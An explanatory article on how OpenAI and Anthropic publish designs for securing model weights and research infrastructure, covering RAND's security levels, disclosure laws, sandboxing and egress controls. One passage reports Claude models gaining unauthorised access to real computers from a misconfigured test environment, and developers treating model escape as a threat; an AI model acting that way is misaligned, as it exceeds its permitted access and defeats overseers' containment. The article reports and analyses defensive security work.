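# How frontier AI developers publish designs for securing their own infrastructure

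## What AI developers protect and what they have published about it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Since 2023, some of these companies have published accounts of how they protect the weights and the computers that hold them. A few describe systems in daily use. Others are easily mistaken for such descriptions but recommend measures that the companies had not yet built.

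### Why a copied file gives away the model

A trained model is stored as one or more files. OpenAI wrote in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) that producing them takes algorithms, curated training data and vast amounts of computing power. A thief who copies the files gets the benefit of all three without paying for any of them.

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a million words of output would cost under seven dollars. A thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

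Developers also can't supervise a stolen copy. Customers normally use a model through an API, an online connection that lets the developer watch for misuse and cut people off. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, made the same point about models whose developers release the weights on purpose, noting that others are less able to monitor what people do with a model they run on their own machines. No one can recall a leaked file, either. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

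### Why weights are hard to lock up

Model weights are useful almost only when they are online. Every ChatGPT request has to reach a machine with the weights loaded, and researchers have to load them onto research clusters to develop the next model. Many organisations protect other digital secrets by keeping them offline. OpenAI compared weights with two such secrets, the root keys that underpin trust between computers on the internet, which can be permanently disconnected and split among several people, and the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency.

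Encryption protects model weights in storage, but a computer must decrypt them before it can run the model. An attacker who controls that computer, or has the login of someone authorized to use it, doesn't need to break the encryption. Confidential inference would reduce this risk by running the model in hardware-isolated memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technique promising but not yet ready for production.

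RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public API, and installation at another organisation's site. Two facts help the defender in all five. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Most people who work with weights also never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them an interface that answers queries without handing the file over. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access beyond such an interface fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops.

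### The other assets

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes unreleased model weights as the most important assets in the company's research clusters, and also lists algorithmic secrets and credentials.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques that make models better or cheaper. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes in this category network designs, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it more efficiently. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

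Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model the same day, while someone who steals a technique still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. The technique can then improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded from one model generation to the next.

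Techniques are also harder to contain. They exist in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to leak in casual conversation. The 2026 report lists 44 ways to obtain them. Participating experts rated routes that rely on people, such as careless talk and recruited staff, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main remedy is to limit what each person knows, which disrupts researchers' daily work far more than locking a central file does.

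Credentials (passwords, keys and service accounts) matter because they give access to everything else a developer protects. An attacker with a researcher's valid login can request the weights just as the researcher would.

Training code, and the automated pipelines that build and deploy it, are at risk of sabotage as well as theft, because someone who can change the code can sabotage the model. The threats Anthropic identifies to its software include a compromised AI agent that introduces a malicious change and poisoned outside code that an agent accepts as trusted. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not sabotage, so its scale is only a partial measure of a company's overall security.

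### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

That scale is nonetheless the common reference point. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government, the security industry and elsewhere, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the original's outputs without accessing the file that holds its weights. The list also includes bribery, extortion, planting job candidates, tampering with supplies, armed break-ins and military takeover.

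RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by what they can do, and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every measure from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, minimal permissions, internal reviews |
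| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a key management system, external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, multi-party approval, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
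| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

A competitor that hires industrial spies belongs at SL3, since RAND has no separate security level for competitors. RAND also put insiders at SL3, because stopping either takes a similar investment. A company at SL2 has therefore not planned for attacks by its own staff, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2.

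To assign defences to security levels, RAND had the experts estimate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. The score represented the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace protection. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it defends against. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes of attacker.

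These scores pool the opinions of experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND suspected that its estimates were too low, since most advanced operations never become public. It described the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

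By 2026 developers had also begun to treat their own models as an adversary, a class the scale does not include. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it now had to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems. A month earlier it had reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers from a misconfigured outside test environment. Anthropic said its internal security had played no part in those incidents, but from then on it counted escape as a risk alongside theft.

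### Four kinds of publication

Whether a published measure counts as evidence about a company's security depends on what sort of document it appears in.

A proposal recommends measures without asserting that they are in place. In an early one, *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic argued that nobody should have standing access to critical systems, and that employees should have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic said it was "in the process of implementing" its recommendations, but outsiders could not tell how far along it was. OpenAI's *Reimagining* post is also a proposal, and the company wrote that its six measures would still need research and investment.

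A reference design is a layout that others can build from, whether or not its author uses it. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published one for confidential inference. Reviewers can check the logic of such a design, but they can't tell from it whether any customer's request passes through a system built that way. Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs already knew RAND's scale, having co-written the 2024 report that set it out. Irregular's summary of that report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, now lists him as chief executive of Irregular, a security company.

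A description of a running system is a factual claim that could be false. OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research clusters is one such description, but the company introduced its list of protections for weights with "These measures may include", which doesn't confirm that any particular measure is in use. Anthropic published a description in May 2025 when it activated its ASL-3 protections, a tier of safeguards that its own policy requires for more dangerous models, and kept the right to change the measures or turn them off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers both finished and unfinished work. The company had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, while many workloads remained paused until they met them.

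Finally, some published documents list goals. Anthropic (2026) maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates, as required by its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic dates version 3.0 of that policy to 24 February 2026. Goals don't describe present security, but outsiders can follow their progress. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), a public archive, records how the company set, revised and graded its goal for a project to prototype research under extreme security. The company first set 15 May as the deadline for an inventory and cost analysis, then moved it to 30 September to free people for other security work. In October it judged the substantive parts "broadly achieved", although it had not focused on the physical controls that the goal had included.

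### The publications in order

| Date | Publisher | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Anthropic | Two-person control and secure development practices | Proposal |
| 3 May 2024 | OpenAI | Six security measures for future AI infrastructure | Proposal |
| 5 June 2024 | OpenAI | Security of its research supercomputers | Description |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Safeguards under ASL-3 | Description |
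| June 2025 | Anthropic and Pattern Labs | Confidential inference | Reference design |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | First goals of the Frontier Safety Roadmap | List of goals |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Isolation and monitoring of research workloads | Description, partly of work under way |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Containment of models and hardening of internal systems | Description |
| 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Revised Roadmap, with new goals for data centres | List of goals |

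The table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or the Chinese developers have disclosed. According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta all have confidential-computing clouds in production, built to keep users' data from the companies that host the machines. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), ministers encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before that November's AI Safety Summit. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* mostly referred readers to a blog post for the company's views and practices.

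Accounts of particular attacks are a separate kind of publication. For instance, OpenAI's *Security* page lists a 30 September 2026 post about a coordinated distillation campaign that the company disrupted.

These documents do not provide enough information to assign a developer a RAND security level. For example, OpenAI's multi-party approval for access to weights appears in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but SL3 also includes dozens of other measures, many of which OpenAI's post does not mention. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk had to estimate the developers' levels personally because they were not publicly stated. Anthropic comes closest to stating a level in its Roadmap, where it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights but adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attempts.

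## Deciding whether to publish, and for which readers

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish some account of how they secure unreleased model weights. An EU code adds further duties, and a New York law will follow in January 2027. Developers still choose how much detail to add and who receives the details they don't publish.

### Why developers publish

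Anthropic explains its reasons for publishing most fully in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Many of the goals require people in different departments to coordinate. The company hopes that stating the goals in public will act as a "forcing function", a commitment that makes the work hard to put off. It believes its Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect on its ASL-3 protections.

The Roadmap's record is mixed evidence that publishing goals binds a company to them. By October 2026 Anthropic had finished one goal, on attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, more than two months early. That same month it retired a goal on the alignment of its models, after testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic had to explain the decision, but a paragraph was enough, so publishing the goal hadn't bound it very tightly.

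Anthropic also hopes that the goals will inspire other developers to publish their own, so that it can learn from them. It wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practices are heading. On a separate page about its security controls, Anthropic says it wants to help all labs and makes recommendations for government regulation. Doing both suits Anthropic's interests, since a company gains from rules that resemble what it already does.

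Developers also have a commercial motive to publish. When the UK government encouraged them to publish their safety policies in 2023, it argued that transparency can raise public trust, which drives adoption of AI. Recruiting security staff is another plausible reason, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in the Roadmap, nor does OpenAI in the governance document it wrote for regulators.

### What publication can cost

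Anthropic removed parts of the public Roadmap to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Anthropic gives no example of a publication making an attack easier, so the size of that risk is a matter of judgement. The risk rises with the benefit, because a description detailed enough for another lab to build from is also detailed enough for a competitor to learn from and an intruder to plan around.

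Publishing a design also gives people a text they can use against the developer if its practice differs. Before 2026, such a difference mostly threatened the developer's reputation, but it can now lead to a fine.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main publishing duty on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. One is the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

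SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the duty covers a model that customers already use through an API but can't download. The law's wording on this topic also leaves out algorithmic secrets. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

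Under SB 53, a developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require it to send that information to the state.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer can incur the penalty by publishing nothing, by failing to follow its own framework, or by making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance or how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

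These rules require a developer to publish, but they also make each specific promise a possible violation, which discourages detail. A company that writes "multi-party approval" has less to get wrong than one that states how many people must approve and for which systems. The ban on false statements also covers statements outside the framework, so it could plausibly apply to a voluntary blog post that overstates how a company guards its weights. Proposals and reference designs carry less of this risk because they contain no claims about what the company runs.

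The company's own staff are best placed to notice a false claim. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Outsiders may never hear of a failure, because a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury.

### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the EU's counterpart. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

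Under the chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a signatory first defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. It then adopts the security measures listed in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same aims. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights several of these measures: an internal register of every device and location that holds weights, a ban on unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or equipment. A model less capable than one that anybody can download is exempt, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

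The signatory must give most of the detail to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office receives a Model Report that describes every security measure, how the measures meet the Security Goal, and how far they align with international standards or other guidance (the code's example is RAND's 2024 report). The signatory must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. It may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

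The public gets much less. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates AI models, the developer publishes summaries of the framework and the Model Report "as necessary". Even the full framework needs only a "high-level description" of processes and measures, according to the code as quoted in the template. California therefore relies mainly on a public document from which developers may omit some information, while the EU relies on a confidential one that allows almost no omissions.

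### New York's RAISE Act

As of December 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amended text repeats California's ten topics and its redaction rule almost word for word. The main change for anyone writing about security is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

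The state has begun preparing to enforce the act. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). No one has yet tested how much more a developer must write to satisfy "in detail." A separate New York State Senate bill would have outside verifiers judge whether a company's redactions are lawful and where its framework needs more detail.

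### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a company writes when the law is the main reader. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the one document serves both as its California framework and as its public summary under the EU code. In the version available in May 2026, security takes up two of its twenty pages, mostly in a table with four rows:

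| Subject | What OpenAI states |
|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Encryption in storage and in transit, monitoring, multifactor login, multi-party approval, logging, physical access controls and inspections |
| Interfaces to the weights | Authorised staff only, regular reviews of access, rate limits and monitoring |
| Insiders | Screening and training, monitoring for unusual activity, models run in sandboxes with egress restricted by default |
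| Assurance | Red teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification |

Almost any large technology company could claim most of the controls on this list. OpenAI doesn't state how many people can reach the weights, how many must approve a request, or how tight the rate limits are. Insiders are the only class of attacker it says the controls should stop, and it doesn't claim to meet any RAND security level. By contrast, one example in METR's template requires the developer to reach RAND's SL3 before building a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself.

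The legal duty may still have affected the wording. OpenAI hedged its 2024 list of protections for weights, but in the Framework it states outright that encryption, monitoring and access controls protect them. California's Attorney General could challenge that claim if it were false. OpenAI keeps the hedge in one place, writing that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access to the interfaces.

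OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it has designated for California. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to severe risks, including practices that go further than the law requires. OpenAI says it needs separate documents so that it can use different definitions and update the science. The separation is also legally convenient, because the duty to comply with a published framework applies most clearly to the California document.

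### The ladder of readers

A developer can write several versions of the same account and give the fuller ones to fewer people. The readers range from the general public, who get the least detail, to the company's own staff and board, who get the most.

Rival labs can reuse a design without asking only if it is public, and only then can researchers and journalists compare it with later events. Attackers can also read the public version, and nobody can recall it once others have copied it, so it has to leave out anything that would still help an intruder years later. As a result, readers have to judge its security claims without much of the evidence.

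Customers can receive more under a confidentiality agreement. The usual example is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor describes whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The company typically shows the report to business customers who promise not to pass it on. OpenAI cites such audits in its Framework. These audits give a buyer better evidence than a web page does, but they mostly test ordinary corporate controls, and passing one doesn't show that a company could keep an intelligence agency away from its model weights. The agreement also stops a customer who spots a weakness from warning anyone else, and the report is more likely to leak as more customers receive it.

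Vetted reviewers can go further and inspect the systems themselves. Illinois will make some of this compulsory. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described a bill requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. The state has since enacted it (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and Chip Dispatch gives 2027 as the start date. Anthropic has separately committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outsiders usually have. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. Both matter because a reviewer who depends on the company for money or access has reason to be lenient. The public must also take the reviewer's verdict on trust unless the reviewer can publish the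 findings.

Regulators, unlike invited reviewers, can penalise a company that refuses or misleads them. How much they see varies widely. The EU's AI Office gets the nearly unredacted Model Report, while California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. California's lawmakers first planned to make those internal assessments public, but later moved them into confidential filings. California and New York exempt such filings from public records requests.

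Confidential filing carries its own security risk. A document that lists every protection around a frontier model is worth stealing, and once a developer files it, its safety depends on a government network as well as the company's. New York's office may also pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggested using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. Other states would then not have to collect the same information separately, but more people would read each report.

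The narrowest audience is staff and board only. Anthropic shares the unredacted Roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help choose its directors. The people doing the work can then read the real goals, and some of them would know if the company's public claims were untrue. Outsiders learn nothing directly from this version. It also isn't especially secret, because many people can read a document that the company considers useful to attackers. A disgruntled or bribed employee could copy a security plan far more easily than the model weights, though the plan is less valuable.

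## Describing a protected research environment

OpenAI published the earliest detailed account of a frontier developer's research environment on 5 June 2024. Parts of it are now out of date, and in August 2026 the company announced stricter rules for isolating the programs that run on its research clusters. Anthropic instead announced a plan to build a small prototype of a far stricter environment, then reported on the work as it progressed.

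### OpenAI's research clusters in June 2024

OpenAI called its account a "current snapshot" and offered it to help other labs secure their own systems. The post ended with an invitation to apply for a job at OpenAI. McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, called the post a "rare glimpse".

The clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI managed them with Kubernetes, widely used software that decides which program runs on which machine. The design had to keep model weights and other secrets from leaving while giving researchers enough access to work quickly, and OpenAI acknowledged that these aims conflict. Its "Threat Model" section listed what OpenAI was protecting but named no class of attacker, so a reader can't tell whether the design was meant to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Defense's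 *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* (2022) names possible insider threats, including administrators, users and cloud service providers. OpenAI didn't discuss whether its defences covered Microsoft's staff.

An intruder would first meet the login system. OpenAI used Entra ID, Microsoft's service for checking who is signing in, which adjusts its checks to the risk of each login and flags unusual logins. This mainly hinders someone using a stolen password from an unfamiliar place, and does much less to stop a malicious researcher who signs in normally. OpenAI also gave its staff a secure route into the research environment through a VPN, an encrypted connection.

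Inside the clusters, role-based access control tied each account's permissions to its holder's work, so an attacker with one researcher's account got only that researcher's permissions. Admission policies then checked each job before it started, through admission controllers, which are plugins that intercept requests to the system, according to the Kubernetes documentation. For example, a policy could refuse a job that asked for full control of its machine, even if the researcher had permission to start jobs. OpenAI used these policies to limit each job's privileges and network access.

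The network rules limited what an intruder could do after reaching something worth stealing. Kubernetes applies no network policies unless an administrator adds them, so traffic inside a new cluster is unrestricted, according to Cloud Native Now's *The NSA Wants the Network Locked Down*. OpenAI's clusters instead blocked all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved destinations, called an allowlist. A thief inside the environment couldn't simply send the weights to a rented server, and malicious software couldn't contact whoever had planted it.

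Every entry on an allowlist is another place data can go, so OpenAI tried to keep the list short by using private links, which connect a cluster to a cloud service, such as storage, without crossing the internet. The stores that held model weights were also behind private links, which made them harder to reach from outside. As OpenAI described them, these controls limited where data could go, but the company didn't mention a limit on how much could leave or how fast. Such a limit is useful because frontier model weights are so large.

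OpenAI added a tool called gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", but didn't specify which tasks those were. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may gain control of the whole machine. gVisor gives each container a separate kernel to handle requests the program would otherwise send to the shared one. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the tool as extra defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. gVisor's developers say it offers many of the security benefits of a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) while using fewer resources.

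Passwords, keys and service accounts were stored in key management services, which released them only to authorised people and programs. If everyone used these services, an attacker who copied a researcher's code would find no working credentials in it. An internal tool, AccessManager, handled requests for access to the model weights, with multi-party approval. OpenAI withheld the details of how it detects intruders.

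The last part of the design protected the build pipelines, the automated systems that test changes to the infrastructure and then install them. Pipelines need powerful credentials, and anyone who can start a pipeline may be able to use them. OpenAI restricted who could create, open or trigger these pipelines, and who could reach the machines that run them. New code needed approval from more than one person before it could go live, so a single employee or stolen account couldn't rewrite the clusters' defences. OpenAI also kept the intended configuration in code, and the pipeline enforced it with every change, usually several times a day. An intruder who opened a network route by hand would probably lose it at the next run.

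OpenAI also permitted exceptions, because research sometimes needs things that the rules forbid. The company wrote that in some cases it was "vital" to allow an exception and add other controls to compensate. For example, an experiment that needs an unapproved website might run on machines that hold no weights. The exceptions make the rest of the account harder to judge, because OpenAI didn't disclose how many existed, who granted them or whether they expired. A developer could publish who grants exceptions and whether they expire without telling an attacker where the exceptions are.

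The 2024 account is somewhat stronger evidence than its hedged list of protections for weights suggests. Most of the architecture section is in the plain present tense, and the egress rule appears both there and in the list. The hedge therefore probably reflects cautious drafting more than doubt about whether the egress rule existed.

### How the account aged

Some of the 2024 details no longer describe the whole system. OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, an undated job advertisement, covers "multi-cloud infrastructure", data centres and hardware that the team manages directly, so readers can't assume that everything still runs on Azure. Entra ID and Azure's private links are Microsoft products. Any research clusters elsewhere would need equivalents, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparable account of them.

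OpenAI's newer legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is less likely to go out of date, but only because it is so general. It covers this part of the design in a single sentence about sandboxes and restricted egress. A sandbox is any confined space for running a program, weak or strong, so the sentence would have been equally accurate before and after August 2026, when OpenAI decided that many of its workloads needed stronger sandboxes.

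### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

Two events prompted the changes: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and test results for Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its scale. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

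That possibility changes what a research environment has to withstand. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, the model often writes and runs code. The clusters therefore execute a great deal of code that no person has written or read. OpenAI's 2024 account focused on keeping people away from the weights and did not discuss the model's own code as a threat.

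On 18 August OpenAI said it now required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model or from another untrusted source. The requirement also covered software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. This would presumably include a program that reads and scores a model's answers, even though it never runs them as code. In 2024 OpenAI had used gVisor at its discretion, for tasks it considered riskier. By August 2026 extra isolation was compulsory for a whole category of work, although the company didn't name the technology it was using.

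The network requirement is the most informative of the new statements. OpenAI designed its controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. If all outgoing traffic passes through one gateway that enforces the allowlist, anyone who controls the gateway can ignore the list, however short it is. The new requirement means that a separate barrier must still block access if the gateway is compromised.

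Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the principle more broadly in *The Defender's Window*, writing that the company was designing systems in which several independent controls must fail at once before anything catastrophic happens. RAND's higher levels likewise call for multiple independent layers of security, but OpenAI did not say how many controls it meant. A stated property of this kind is more useful to a reviewer than a list of products, because the reviewer can assume that an attacker controls each component in turn and check whether a route out exists. The property can also stay the same when the company changes cloud provider.

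OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. When many workloads depend on one service, an attacker who takes it over may be able to reach all of them. The company reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when no one is using them. The 2024 account had described expiring permissions only for sensitive resources, so the two statements don't conflict, but a reader could easily have thought the earlier rule was broader than it was. To find remaining gaps, OpenAI was investing in automated tests that use its own models to simulate attacks.

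In the week of the 7 August announcement, members of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had slowed its testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

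Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks. On 18 August the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and so were a "significant number" of Astra workloads that didn't yet meet the new standard. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments ahead of other work.

Isolation doesn't account for all of this delay. OpenAI also used the two-week pause to extend its monitoring, and it was holding back the largest run partly to gather more evidence about how its models behave. It didn't say how much money or computing power the isolation work took. The pauses are still better evidence of real change than the adjectives used to describe it, because a company has little reason to stop its own training for a change that exists only on paper. Other developers can also take the pauses as a warning about leaving this work until late. OpenAI's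 workloads had been set up under looser rules, so it had to examine them one by one, under pressure.

In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

### Anthropic's prototype of a stricter environment

Anthropic had begun asking in February 2026 what a much more isolated way of working would cost. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap included a goal for "moonshot R&D", meaning ambitious security projects that might fail. The company expected that it might one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic listed several candidate projects and promised to start between one and three of them by 1 April:

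- a small mock research environment under extreme security
- a study of using confidential computing through the whole of model development
- a trial in which all staff, including researchers, would use models only through APIs and never handle the raw weights
- continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles
- an attempt to identify the company's most valuable algorithmic secrets and protect them better

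On 2 April it announced two projects, the mock environment and a way of proving which model had produced a given output.

The mock environment was meant to simulate, at very small scale, isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical security. These features resemble RAND's SL5 benchmark. Isolation obstructs the fast access to data, outside software and one another's work that researchers normally depend on, and Anthropic wanted to know how much productivity it would lose. It could estimate the loss from a small copy of its workflows without disrupting the real ones.

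The first phase covered only an inventory of components and an analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic would then decide within two weeks whether to continue. When Anthropic moved the deadline from May to September, it put the freed resources into "Leveling up across the board", its goal of making many ordinary security improvements by July 2027, and argued that this would do more for safety. The argument is reasonable, since a prototype protects nothing until someone deploys it, but the public had only the company's word that the change was worthwhile.

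When Anthropic gave the new date, it also disclosed that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If Anthropic is right, the protections in the most demanding part of RAND's scale would come too late for the models that most need them. Anthropic had reached this view before finishing the first phase, and hoped the work would give it a "more confident and grounded" view.

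In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. It had also studied the systems that would take longest to change before it could operate with no outside connection. Most of the effort went into prototype environments where staff ran workloads to measure how much productivity fell. The company had also listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It planned to run inference (the use of a finished model to produce answers) in isolated environments "in the near future".

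That last plan suggests that Anthropic now thinks isolation is practical for inference, which needs fewer tools and people than research does. It is unclear whether Anthropic thinks the same of research, because the update gives no revised verdict. The update also omits the productivity loss that the prototype was meant to measure and the estimates of cost and time from the first phase. Those figures would be the project's most useful result for other developers, who face the same decision.

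Because Anthropic did not focus on physical controls, the prototype can't show how well the environment would withstand someone who enters the building. It probably also understates the burden on staff, who would have to put up with searches, restricted rooms and more work on site. On the same day, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its "Leveling up" goal because it was building more data centres. Physical security therefore remains on the Roadmap, but under a different goal with a later deadline.

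### Inference verification

Anthropic's second project addresses sabotage. An attacker who gets into a developer's systems might alter a model after training, or substitute another one, and leave the original files in place. Anthropic's remedy is to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights, which an altered model would fail. The technique does not stop a thief from copying the weights and running them elsewhere.

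By October Anthropic had a prototype that ran this check on production inference. While developing it, the company had begun signing all its internal token traffic, the word fragments that its models read and write. A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key, and it no longer matches if the message changes. The signing had caught one fault, which Anthropic described as extremely rare and benign.

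Finding one harmless fault shows that the signatures can reveal a real discrepancy in live traffic, but not that the system would catch an attacker who was trying to avoid detection. A signature shows that text has not changed since a machine signed it, but the weight check is needed to tell whether the machine was running the right model. Anthropic described the signing as already covering all internal traffic. The weight check was still a prototype, and Anthropic didn't disclose how much inference it covered or how it made the comparison.

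The company originally called the project "provable inference". It changed the name to "inference verification" because it had come to think that several methods could give high assurance, and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The new name also implies a weaker guarantee, because verification can mean a check that is very likely to catch a substitution rather than a proof of which weights produced an output.

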